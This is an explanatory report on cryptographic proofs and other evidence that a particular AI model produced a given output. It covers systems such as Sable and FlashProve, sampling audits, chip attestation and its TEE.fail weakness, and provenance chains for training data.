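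Proof systems use an integer version of the model. In Sable, every weight becomes a whole number between −127 and 127, and the weights in each column share a scale. With a scale of 1/128, a weight of 0.3 becomes 38, which represents about 0.297. Solberg also specifies how to do every later rounding, how to break ties between equally good tokens and when to stop, so that each combination of prompt and seed gives exactly one output.

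The proof then does its arithmetic in a finite field, the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with results wrapping round at p like the hours on a clock. Sable uses p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, about 2.1 billion, so each number fits in one machine word and the arithmetic is fast.

Each step of the model becomes an equation in this field. Take the step "divide 1,003 by 16 and round to the nearest whole number". The prover adds 8 (half of 16) so that rounding down gives the right answer, and supplies a quotient and a remainder:

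1,003 + 8 = 16 × 63 + 3.

The answer is 63. The checker must also confirm that the remainder is between 0 and 15, because 16 × 62 + 19 equals 1,011 too, and a dishonest prover could use that equation to claim the answer is 62.

Wrapping round gives a dishonest prover another way to cheat. If p were 101, the product 12 × 9 = 108 would wrap to 7, and a checker who only compared numbers in the field would accept 7 as the answer. Sable therefore has limits that keep both sides of every equation below p. For example, a sum of 2¹⁵ products of numbers no larger than 127 stays below 2²⁹. When Solberg removed one of these limits as a test, the system accepted a forged proof it had previously rejected.

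### Checking a matrix product without computing it

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s that a checker can test a claimed product much faster than by multiplying again. Suppose

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]],

and the prover claims that AB = C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. The checker draws a random vector, say v = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it:

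- Bv = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), so A(Bv) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143).
- Cv = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143).

The two sides agree. If the prover changes the 50 to 51, Cv becomes (63, 145) and the checker catches the error.

For matrices 5,120 numbers wide, the width of Solberg's example model, computing the product directly takes about 134 billion multiplications, while this test takes about 79 million. A wrong product can still pass by chance. In a row with errors, the test multiplies each error by the matching random number and adds up the results, and it misses the errors if the total is zero. Once the checker has drawn all but one of the random numbers that multiply an error in that row, only one value of the last makes the total zero, so the chance of a miss is at most 1/p.

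The prover must not know v in advance. A prover who knew that v would be (1, 2) could change the bottom row of C from (43, 50) to (45, 49) and still pass the check, because 45 + 98 is also 143.

This test has a serious drawback for a hosted model, because the checker needs all of A and B, and one of them contains the provider's weights. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published around 1990, reduces the same kind of claim to a single number for each matrix.

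Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and write each matrix as a formula in its row and column numbers:

- A(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k
- B(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y
- C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

At 0 and 1 these formulas give the entries of the matrices (for example, C(1, 1) = 50), but the checker can also put in other numbers. The rule for multiplying matrices still holds there:

C(x, y) = A(x, 0)·B(0, y) + A(x, 1)·B(1, y).

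The checker picks a random point, say x = 2 and y = 3. The claimed product gives C(2, 3) = 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100, so the prover has to show that the sum on the right is 100 as well. The prover sends the terms of that sum as a formula in k:

g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².

The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, then draws a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144. The prover must still show that A(2, 4) × B(4, 3) = 144. It claims that the factors are 9 and 16, which match the formulas above.

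Suppose the prover claims 51 instead of 50. C(2, 3) becomes 106, so the prover must send a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, such as 40 + 18k + 8k². At k = 4 this gives 240, but the true factors still multiply to 144. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so a cheating prover passes each round of this kind with probability at most 2 divided by the size of the field.

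For larger matrices, the prover and the checker write k in binary and process one digit per round, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. Sable draws the random numbers for these rounds from an enlarged field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which keeps the total chance of successful cheating across the 12 rounds below 2⁻¹¹⁹.

This leaves two claims, one about each matrix. The claim A(2, 4) = 9 is about this layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. The prover and the checker therefore repeat the procedure on that layer and work backwards until they reach the prompt, which the checker has. The claim B(4, 3) = 16 is about the weights, and the prover needs the commitment to prove it.

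### Tables, openings and hashes

Low-degree equations can't express softmax or the activation functions in a language model, so Sable looks up their results in tables fixed beforehand. Activation functions replace each number with its value on a curve between the model's matrix multiplications. Softmax sets how much each earlier token counts when the model processes the current one. It raises *e* to the power of each token's score and divides each result by the total. To compute this, Sable subtracts each score from the largest one, looks up the corresponding power of *e* as a whole number from 0 to 1,024, adds the results, and looks up a reciprocal in another table to do the division.

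The prover then has to show that every answer came from the table. Take a small table of squares: (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9). The checker draws a random number, say 10, and turns each pair into one number by adding ten times the second entry to the first, which gives 0, 11, 42 and 93. If the model looked up 2, then 3, then 2 again, the lookups become 42, 93 and 42. LogUp, a method that Ulrich Haböck published in 2022, compares two sums at a random number Z:

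1/(Z − 42) + 1/(Z − 93) + 1/(Z − 42) = 2/(Z − 42) + 1/(Z − 93).

The left side has one term per lookup, and the right side has one term per table row, multiplied by the number of times the prover claims the model used that row. If the prover claims that 2² = 5, the left side contains 1/(Z − 52), and the two sides can be equal at only a tiny share of the possible values of Z, whatever counts the prover gives.

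In a field with p elements, adding up p copies of anything gives 0, so this test would miss a false lookup that a prover repeated p times. That is possible only in a model that makes at least p lookups. With 16,384 tokens, Sable's model makes about 700 billion, far more than p. Solberg closes the loophole by splitting the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, about half of p, and counting each group separately.

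The prover can now open the commitment to prove that B(4, 3) = 16. The weights in B form the list (5, 6, 7, 8). For y = 3, the prover folds the list by replacing each neighbouring pair (*a*, *b*) with (1 − 3)*a* + 3*b*, which gives (8, 10). Folding again with k = 4 gives (1 − 4) × 8 + 4 × 10 = 16. Each fold halves the list, so a column of eight million weights takes 23 folds.

Before the prover hashes the weights into a Merkle tree, it encodes the list of weights with an error-correcting code that doubles its length. Any two different lists then differ in more than half of their positions. The prover also commits to the folded lists, and the checker asks for the values at random positions to check that each fold follows from the one before. A prover who folded a different list would produce errors at so many positions that the checker would almost certainly find one. Sable checks 153 positions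 in every column.

The Fiat–Shamir transformation makes the proof non-interactive by replacing the checker's random numbers with hashes, about a million of them in a Sable proof. Solberg puts the soundness error of the interactive proof at 2⁻¹⁰³, counting a small puzzle that makes each attempt require more computation. An attacker who could compute 2⁶⁰ hashes would succeed with probability at most about 2⁻⁴³. This bound assumes an ideal hash function, but a provider can't choose a program that suits the attack by Khovratovich and colleagues, because Sable's program is fixed and public. Solberg also insists that the tables and other constants never come from the server, since a server that chose the tables could change what the model computes.

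### The systems of late 2026

Early systems could prove inferences only for small models. In 2021, zkCNN used the sumcheck protocol to prove convolutions, the main operation in many image-recognition networks. In 2024, zkLLM added table lookups and proved inferences for language models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

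Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the company's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's earlier public commitment to prototype a way of "signing" outputs that ties them to a specific set of weights. The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only part of the network, about 17 billion of about 400 billion parameters. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to figures from Anthropic's report cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

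A company called Attestable announced a third system in August. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives the system's published results, which Attestable labels alpha. Attestable has not named its proof system or released its code, so outsiders can't check the results. If the results hold up, its proofs are by far the easiest to send and verify.

| | FlashProve | Sable | Attestable (company's figures) |
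|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
| Hardware | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 | One H100 |
| Speed | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds (about 44 a second) | 53 to 77 tokens a second |
| GPU time compared with running the model | Roughly 70 to 95 times prompt processing in vLLM | 41 to 50 times Sable's own serving program | – |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 4 to 8 MiB |
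| Time to verify | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core | Under 0.7 seconds |
| Longest context | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens tested | 16K tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Company says its proofs are zero-knowledge |

Most of the 110 tokens that FlashProve handles each second are prompt tokens. The system handles windows of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24, and by default each proof checks only the one token that follows the window. At this speed, a full batch takes nearly four minutes, or about nine seconds per request. One request on its own takes 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method that shares the model's name. Anthropic also tried checking every token of the reply and found no measurable difference in speed, as Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*.

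The table's overhead ratios for Sable and FlashProve use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is faster. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a fast and widely used program for serving models, while Solberg compared Sable with a program written specially for its integer version. That program reads prompts more slowly than the usual ones, which makes Sable's ratio look better. Per active parameter and token, FlashProve takes about as long on its mixture of experts as Sable does on ordinary models. On a mixture of experts, Sable takes 6 to 11 times longer than FlashProve.

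Sable can't keep a model's weights secret, because every proof reveals a few of the encoded weights. Solberg estimates that a client could work out all of them after about 19,000 proofs, and therefore recommends the present system for auditors of models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but its commitment also has limited use. The provider takes 39 minutes to prepare a commitment, which covers at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests.

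Solberg puts the cost of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. A hospital group that generates a thousand short discharge summaries a day would pay about $64 a day for proofs and receive about 140 GB of them. That is a minor expense for a hospital group, but the amount of data would be a nuisance, and Solberg says that returning such a proof with every response is impractical. The plan is to replace each proof with a much smaller one showing that the original passes its check, but only parts of this exist so far.

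### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers the integer version of a model, which may differ from the model the provider serves. Anthropic checked 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software against the integer version of the same model. Ticong reports that none of the 192 matched the integer version's top choice at every token.

Small differences are enough to explain this. According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer version and the 16-bit floating-point model disagree about the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the 6.8% rate held for the replies and the disagreements were independent, only about one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. So a mismatch is no evidence that the provider swapped the model, but an honest provider who serves the floating-point model will often be unable to prove that a given reply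 came from it.

Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the 16-bit model on 86.3% of tokens. Many of the differences may be harmless, because a sentence often has more than one good next word. Solberg also ran two standard tests on models from the newer Qwen3 family. The integer versions scored at most 1.6 percentage points lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and at most 1.7 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. These losses are modest, though two common 8-bit formats lost at most half a point on GSM8K.

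The scores don't reflect a change in behaviour. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, while the 16-bit model began only 92 that way. For a discharge summary, that change could matter more than a point or two on an exam. Similarly, if the bank's cut-off is 620, an applicant who scores 619.6 in floating point might score 620 in whole numbers, and the proof would then cover a decision the bank didn't make.

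Solberg's answer is to serve the integer version itself, so that the proof covers what the customer receives. Sable's serving program produces tokens as fast as a common 8-bit format when it handles one request at a time, and at 79% of that format's speed with 32 requests. With 32 requests, it takes 2.7 times as long to read long prompts. Serving the integer version seems right for an assurance case, provided that the physicians also review drafts from that version, because a review of the floating-point model would be evidence about a slightly different system.

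FlashProve has an optional rule that accepts tokens other than the integer version's top-ranked token. The rule makes honest floating-point replies more likely to pass, but it does the same for replies from a different model. Loosening it therefore makes a passing proof weaker evidence of which model produced the reply.

In *FlashProve-Next*, independent researcher Song (2026) objects to integer versions altogether. A provider who serves the floating-point model will sometimes fail to produce a proof, and Song argues that these failures can leak information about hidden parts of the computation. Song proposes leaving the served model unchanged and proving randomly chosen pieces of the floating-point computation, which gives up full coverage. Solberg's approach avoids most of these failures, because a provider who serves the integer version is unable to produce a proof only if a number leaves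 its permitted range. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 sequences designed to cause failures.

The hospital should also ask which parts of the reply a proof covers. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that most chatbots use. It also doesn't detect whether a reply has been cut short, so a draft that stopped before the list of medicines could come with a valid proof. Sable proves that the reply ended where the stopping rule requires. It also derives the sampling seed partly from a random number that the client sends, so the server can't choose the seed directly. The server could still refuse requests until it gets a favorable seed, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

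Sable's client must see the full prompt, including any instructions the provider adds. This would not be a problem for the London hospital trust, which wrote its own prompt, but it would be for a provider that keeps its instructions secret.

FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens for the prompt and reply combined, which is less than two typed pages. A patient's notes alone would usually exceed that. Anthropic describes the system as a research prototype, and its researchers call it intermediate progress, according to Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026). The company has announced no plan to add it to its commercial Claude models.

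Anthropic used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, complete and zero-knowledge. The release includes two verifiers. Lean guarantees that the slow one accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast one, written in C++ for everyday use, has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system, and that somebody has to compare them by hand. A hospital could reduce the risk by running the slow verifier on a random sample of proofs and on any that people dispute.

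The program that generates the proofs has no formal guarantee. A bug in it could expose the provider's weights, but matters less to the hospital, because soundness has to hold against every prover, including a broken or dishonest one. The program's running time could also expose the weights, a risk that Anthropic acknowledges but left for later. FlashProve also doesn't try to hide the model's architecture.

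Even a perfect proof doesn't show that the committed weights belong to the advertised model. Hollow-LLM shows that a committed model can be largely empty. Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total, so a layer whose last matrix is all zeros changes nothing. A provider could commit to a model with 64 layers, 60 of them empty, and charge for a large model while running a small one. The proofs would be valid, and if the commitment hides the weights, the customer couldn't see the zeros.

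For open models this is easy to prevent, because anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published file. For secret models, someone has to connect the commitment with evidence about the model's quality. An auditor with access to the weights could compute the commitment from the file it tested. An evaluator without access could demand a proof with every test answer and publish the results with the commitment. If the hospital's proofs refer to that commitment, its drafts come from the model that produced those results. That model might still be mostly zeros, but if it did well on tests that resemble the hospital's work, the main harm to the hospital would be paying too much.

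## Cheaper evidence that the right model ran

Full proofs of inference take roughly 40 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model, and FlashProve, which keeps the weights secret, can't handle more than 1,024 tokens. A hospital can get evidence with far less GPU time if it leaves part of the computation unchecked, relies on a chip maker, or finds a checker who has a copy of the weights.

### Proving a random part

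A provider can commit to a whole computation and then prove only the parts that somebody else picks at random. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) cuts the model into chunks, about two per layer. The provider commits to all the numbers that pass from each chunk to the next before it learns which chunks it must prove. It always proves the first and last chunks as well, because they tie the computation to the prompt and the reply.

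Suppose a share *s* of the chunks is wrong. A random pick lands on a correct chunk with probability 1 − *s*, so *k* independent picks all miss with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*, and the checker catches the provider with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

If half the chunks are wrong, ten random picks will miss them all about once in a thousand times. A small share of wrong chunks is much harder to detect. Lim and Yong split Llama-2-70B, an older open model, into 163 chunks and proved the first, the last and three random ones. If exactly one of the 161 chunks in between is wrong, the three random picks find it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%.

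A provider that runs a cheaper model to save money gets most of the chunks wrong, so almost any sample exposes it. But someone who wants to change one particular answer can alter the numbers at a single boundary, which makes only the two neighbouring chunks wrong. Sampling three chunks then catches the change 3.7% of the time. Lim and Yong calculate that with a 1.9% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 54 times the gain to deter cheating, even if every request were audited, and 537 times if one request in ten were audited.

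The 70B proof took 21 minutes to make and 46 seconds to check, and checking it didn't require the weights. Running the integer version of the model beforehand took 13.5 hours on ordinary processors, so the method is still far from ready to be offered as a service. On TinyLlama, a much smaller model, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all 47. The proofs do not hide the weights, and TinyLlama's integer version picks the same next token as the floating-point model only 85% of the time. Both researchers work for TrueOpen, which funded the work and plans to use the protocol.

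The randomness that selects which chunks to check must come from outside the provider. If the provider derives the selection by hashing its own commitment, it can change something and try again until the false chunks aren't selected. Lim and Yong tried this attack on GPT-2 with two false chunks out of 25. Even when the protocol sampled ten chunks, the attack needed three attempts on average, at 12.5 milliseconds each. They therefore want an independent party to supply a random number after the provider has committed. That party must also accept only one commitment per request, or the provider could register many and use one whose false chunks aren't selected.

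### Enough samples to make retrying useless

In FlashProve-Next, Song lets the provider derive the picks by hashing and takes so many samples that retrying doesn't help. Song assumes that a provider can make 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service and wants the total chance of a successful cheat to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. If at least half the computation is wrong, each attempt escapes with probability (1/2)^*k*, so the requirement is

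2⁶⁴ × (1/2)^*k* ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰, which gives *k* ≥ 104.

Song reserves half of the permitted error for other failures, which raises the number of samples to 105 per pool. There are three pools (the work on the prompt, the work on the reply and the choice of each token), so the system draws 315 samples in all. With a random number from outside, a looser error of 2⁻²⁰ and an allowance for 2³⁰ attempts, Song needs 51 samples per pool.

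The guarantee applies only when at least half of a pool is wrong. Under Song's definition, a provider that skips just under half the work, or replaces just under half the tokens, still complies. The 105 checks would still catch many such replies. If 10% of a pool is wrong, they all miss with probability 0.9¹⁰⁵, or about one in 64,000. That is low enough if the provider has only one attempt, but a provider that can retry in private can keep trying until the checks miss. To guarantee detection at 10% despite retries, Song needs 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

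Song defends the threshold by considering how providers could realistically save money. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block of the computation wrong. Mixing two models within one reply requires keeping both in memory and saves less than half the work. This argument seems right for cost-cutting, but it does little to reassure a hospital worried about a single wrong dose in one summary.

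FlashProve-Next checks a block of the served model's floating-point computation by recomputing it from the recorded inputs and accepting any output within the rounding error that the hardware can produce. Because each block starts from recorded inputs, the allowed error doesn't accumulate from layer to layer. In tests on two small models, none of 392,928 honest blocks failed. Song first had to change a default setting in PyTorch, the software that ran the models. With the default, three quarters of the tested prompt-processing results in two operations fell outside the limits even though the computation was honest.

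Error tolerances for individual blocks do not provide a guarantee for the whole model. Lim and Yong cite a construction by Or Zamir in which deviations small enough to pass the check at every layer steer the network's final answer. Song says the system is not meant to address small tampering.

Song also found that a provider could cheat an earlier version by skipping every other layer and recording zeros as the inputs to the skipped blocks. Any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero, so those blocks passed, and the system counted only 0.01% of the computation as wrong although the provider had saved 38% of the work. FlashProve-Next now also counts a block as wrong if something it depends on, up to three steps back, is wrong. This stops the attack with skipped layers, but not a related one that blanks out the earlier part of a prompt in all but the lowest layers. Song estimates that the related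 attack could save about 70% of the work on the prompt, but leaves it out of scope as too exotic. It may still matter to a hospital, because the blanked part could be most of a patient's notes.

These methods still take a lot of computation. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a 315-sample proof took about 1,009 times as long as generating the reply. A 153-sample proof, run with a newer version of the software and a better graphics card, took about 103 times as long as generating the reply. Song has not yet shown that the newer version hides the weights. Full proofs of far larger models have lower overheads, but these are measured against different baselines.

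### Checking one reply in a hundred

To reduce the work, Song suggests proving only 1% of replies. The same formula applies, with replies in place of blocks. If an auditor picks each reply with probability 1% and every check catches a substitution, the probability of catching at least one of *n* substituted replies is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is 1% for a single substituted reply, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500.

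Suppose a hospital group generates a thousand summaries a day and an auditor checks a sample of them. If the provider switched to a cheaper model for half a day, the auditor would almost certainly find out, but would almost certainly miss a single altered summary. The provider must commit to every summary before it learns which ones the auditor has picked.

An auditor can sample replies at random with any kind of proof. Full Sable proofs for 1% of the group's summaries would cost about 64 cents a day instead of $64, and take up 1.4 GB instead of 140 GB. Sampling both replies and the chunks within them is riskier, because the probabilities multiply. If an auditor checks 1% of replies and each check has a 1.9% chance of finding the false chunk, the chance of catching at least one of 500 altered replies is only 9%.

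Batching can also make a sample look larger than it is. Lim and Yong put twelve requests into one proof, which took 182 seconds instead of an estimated 1,188 seconds for separate proofs. The twelve requests share one random draw, so they count as one audit.

### Trusting the chip

Confidential-computing processors can provide evidence about every reply with a small fraction of the overhead. They run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts. According to *TEE.fail*, a research page at Georgia Tech, these environments are meant to protect whole virtual machines or GPUs even from attackers who control the rest of the machine's software.

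A chain of signatures can connect such a chip to a discharge summary. The chip maker's certificate shows that a signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The serving program generates a new key pair, and the chip signs the program's hash together with the new public key and a random number from the hospital. The program checks that the weights match the provider's published commitment, and it signs each draft and its prompt with the new private key. The chip measures only the program, so the link to the weights depends on the program's code, which somebody has to review.

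This evidence covers long prompts and the floating-point model as served, and the weights stay secret. According to measurements Song cites, the protection reduces an H100's throughput by 2.9% when the chip handles 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handles one at a time. Anyone relying on this evidence must also trust the chip maker's keys, firmware and hardware design.

In October 2025, researchers showed how much depends on the hardware. In their attack, called TEE.fail, someone with physical access places a device between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic, according to SecurityWeek. The memory is encrypted, but Intel's and AMD's encryption is deterministic, according to SC Media. The same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same value, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The equipment cost less than $1,000,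 according to The Hacker News (2025), and the researchers extracted secret keys from both companies' processors. Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, were published a few weeks earlier and targeted an older type of memory.

Some of the stolen keys were attestation keys, taken from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Anyone with such a key can sign a statement that the approved software is running when it isn't. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for GPUs, so that AI software could run without that protection. The attack undermines evidence about which model ran as well as the secrecy of the data.

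SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix, and both companies exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise for these products. That is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers on the internet, but it doesn't help a hospital that suspects its provider, because a provider with its own servers has all the physical access it needs. A provider that rents its servers from a separate cloud company would need help from that company's staff. The hospital should therefore ask who can touch the machine. It should also accept signatures only from listed chips in known buildings, since otherwise an attacker could use a key stolen from any one machine to vouch for a computation run anywhere.

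Attestation is also awkward to keep up to date. A provider may change a software library every week, and the usual methods then require it to attest the whole system again. Sun and Evans (2026), in *Composable Attestation*, propose separate attestations for the hardware, the software environment, the libraries and the model, with a way to combine them into one. If A(S) is the attestation of a set of components S, then adding a component C should only require

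A(S ∪ {C}) = A(S) ⊕ A({C}),

where ⊕ is some cryptographic way of combining two attestations. They suggest building this from Merkle trees, from accumulators (short values that stand for a whole set, whatever its size) or from signatures that many parties can merge into one.

Sun and Evans, who work at Dell, give algorithms but no measurements. Their Merkle version sorts the hashes before building the tree so that the result doesn't depend on the order of the components. But a new hash near the start of the list shifts all the later ones into new pairs, so most of the tree has to be recomputed. Accumulators avoid this problem. With any of these methods, the old attestations show only what the other components were when somebody last measured them. A combined attestation shows only that each part is the stated one, so it will still be valid if the new library makes the model drop the last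 page of every record.

### Running the model again

A checker with a copy of the model can also run it again. The checker already has the whole reply, so it can process all the tokens in one pass, which is faster than generating them one by one.

Graphics cards can round the same computation differently, so the checker has to accept small differences without accepting a different model. In TOPLOC, as Song describes it, the provider records the largest values in the model's final hidden state (the numbers from which it predicts the next token) and compresses them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A 1,000-token summary needs about 8 kilobytes. The checker computes the same values and accepts differences that the hardware could have caused.

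Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, compared honest and dishonest results using the scores that a model gives to every possible next token, added up over three test tokens. Honest runs of the same model differed by at most 10.9. A Llama model given a single step of extra training on one text differed from the original by at least 471, and an 8-bit version by at least 3,499. They recommend a threshold between 15 and 20.

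In their protocol, the user hides the three test tokens at random places in an encrypted prompt and compares the scores with a table that a trusted party computed earlier. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test. The test does not show that the provider processed the rest of the prompt, so a provider that leaves out one random token of a 100-token prompt passes 97% of the time. Computing on encrypted prompts is also slow, although a variant that adds noise was about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof for one pass through a 7-billion-parameter model.

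DiFR can use the random seed instead. If the provider and the checker share the seed that determines the model's random choices, their tokens should agree almost everywhere, whereas a cruder version of the model produces tokens that diverge. Song reports that DiFR detects 4-bit versions with an AUC above 0.999, meaning a dishonest sample looks more suspicious than an honest one more than 99.9% of the time. Other methods raise more false alarms. SVIP, which trains a small extra model to recognise the right hidden states, wrongly flags honest providers in up to 3% of cases. At ten checks a day, that could mean a false alarm every three or four days.

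The checker needs the model's weights to work out the correct numbers. TOPLOC and DiFR also require the prompt in readable form. A customer of a model with secret weights can't use these methods, but an auditor with the confidential access that Brundage and colleagues propose could.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) reduces the checking to a single path through the network. The provider commits to every number in the computation. The checker picks one output number at random, asks for the numbers that feed into it, and recomputes it with the true weights. The checker then picks one of those inputs and does the same, layer by layer, back to the prompt. Checking numbers at random places works less well because models that behave differently often differ only in their later layers, so a check in an early layer would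 pass.

The provider's part takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments with image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, a substantially different model never passed the test, and two methods of forging the numbers also failed. The argument for security relies on these experiments and on a conjecture that forging is hard, so a better forging method might succeed. Every opened path also reveals something about the model.

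With refereed delegation, the customer needs even less computing power, provided that at least one of two servers is honest. Both run the model and commit to every intermediate step. If their answers differ, a referee compares their results at the halfway point. If those match, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed stretch until one step remains, then computes that step itself. For a million steps, this takes 20 rounds. Rounding differences could make two honest servers disagree, so both have to do the arithmetic in the same order. Verde, a system of this kind, has a software library that fixes the order, but the library slows inference by 58 to 98%, according to Song.

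### Choosing evidence for the discharge summaries

The readiness column below uses a scale from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). A method is currently deployable if a major provider already uses the commercial technology behind it, near-term if the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration, and requires R&D if it still lacks key components. The lowest grade is speculative. The ratings are this report's own, based on the evidence above. They measure readiness, not strength of protection. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of governing the use of models and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

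| Evidence | What the hospital has to trust | Cost | Are the weights secret? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof of every draft | The cryptography and the checking software | 40 to 95 times running the model | With FlashProve, but not with Sable | Near-term |
| Full proofs of 1% of drafts | Also that the provider can't predict the choice | Adds 40 to 95% | As above | Near-term |
| Proofs of random blocks | The cryptography, and that cheating affects many blocks | 100 to 1,000 times running the model with FlashProve-Next | That is FlashProve-Next's aim; *Seal, Then Sample* doesn't hide them | Requires R&D |
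| Attestation | The chip maker, the serving program and everyone who can touch the server | Reduces throughput by 3 to 15% | Yes | Currently deployable |
| Re-running drafts | A checker who has the weights and reads the notes | One pass per checked draft | Not from the checker | Near-term |
| Refereed delegation | At least one of two servers | Two runs, both slowed | Not from the second server | Requires R&D |

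A hospital that uses a model with secret weights, as the London trust did with GPT-4, can't yet get a full proof for a long set of notes. Its best option is probably to have every draft attested and to have an auditor who holds the weights re-run a random sample. The two checks fail for different reasons. Someone with a stolen chip key could fake an attestation, but the key wouldn't help a cheaper model pass the auditor's check. The provider has to send a fingerprint with each draft before the auditor chooses which ones to re-run. The auditor will also read patients' notes, so the hospital needs a legal basis for sharing them.

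The share of drafts an auditor should check depends on how many there are. In a hospital that produces 20 a day, an auditor who checks 1% has only an 18% chance of noticing that the provider used another model for a whole day. Checking 10% raises this to 88% and requires two extra passes a day.

With an open model, the hospital can re-run drafts itself, or ask for Sable proofs if the provider serves the integer version.

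If a summary harms a patient, the hospital will need evidence about that particular summary, which the auditor has probably never checked. If the provider committed to the computation at the time and kept the data, it can still prove that the right model ran. Lim and Yong's protocol lets an auditor demand more chunks later, up to all of them, but it does not make the provider keep its records. The hospital has to require that in the contract, for long enough that complaints have time to arrive.

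## Proving how a model was trained and tested

A bank can prove that the model it committed to scored an applicant, even if it trained that model on data the law forbids. The supervisor therefore also needs evidence of which loan records the bank used for training, what the training program did with them, and how well the finished model scored borrowers who were not in the training data.

This evidence forms a chain, and neighbouring links have to refer to the same commitments. For the credit model, the chain could look like this:

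1. The bank publishes the Merkle root D of its training records and the root T of the records it keeps for testing.
2. A log or a proof shows that the stated training program, run on the records in D, produced the weights in commitment C.
3. A test report shows that the weights in C, run on the records in T, misjudged 4% of borrowers.
4. Each applicant's score comes with evidence that the weights in C produced it.

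The supervisor also has to check that no record is in both D and T. If the bank sorts the hashes before it builds the tree for D, it can prove that a test record is absent from D by showing the two neighbouring hashes that the record's hash would fall between. This check finds only exact copies. If the taxiing aircraft's camera takes two pictures a tenth of a second apart, their hashes are unrelated even though they show almost the same stretch of runway. The engineers should therefore assign whole taxi runs, rather than single pictures, to training or testing.

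Balan and colleagues also count data collection and preparation as stages that need evidence. In 2025 they knew of no system that covered a model's whole history, and they found no full solution for the stage in which engineers clean and convert the raw data. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) reviewed the literature in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* and found that most of the research is about inference, with much less about data preparation or training. This gap matters to the bank's supervisor because dropping everyone without a fixed address while cleaning the loan records could affect the model more than anything in the training program.

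### Signed records

The easiest evidence to produce is a signed statement. A data supplier signs the files it delivers, an engineer signs the training settings, and a test laboratory signs its results together with the commitment C. This works for a model of any size, including the one used for the hospital's discharge summaries. A signature is still valid if the engineer lied about the settings, but it lets the supervisor hold the engineer responsible.

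C2PA, an open standard from the industry group Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, extends signed statements to a file's whole history. A signed record called a manifest lists who made the file, how, when and from which other files. Those files can have manifests too, so a checker can follow the history back to the start.

If the aircraft's camera signed its pictures this way, the engineers could show that a training image came from a real runway rather than a simulator. But as Balan and colleagues point out, the signature no longer matches once somebody crops or resizes the picture, which engineers usually do before training. The editing software can sign the new version, but the checker then has to trust that software, and an attacker who controls it can sign anything.

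### Logs that somebody can spot-check

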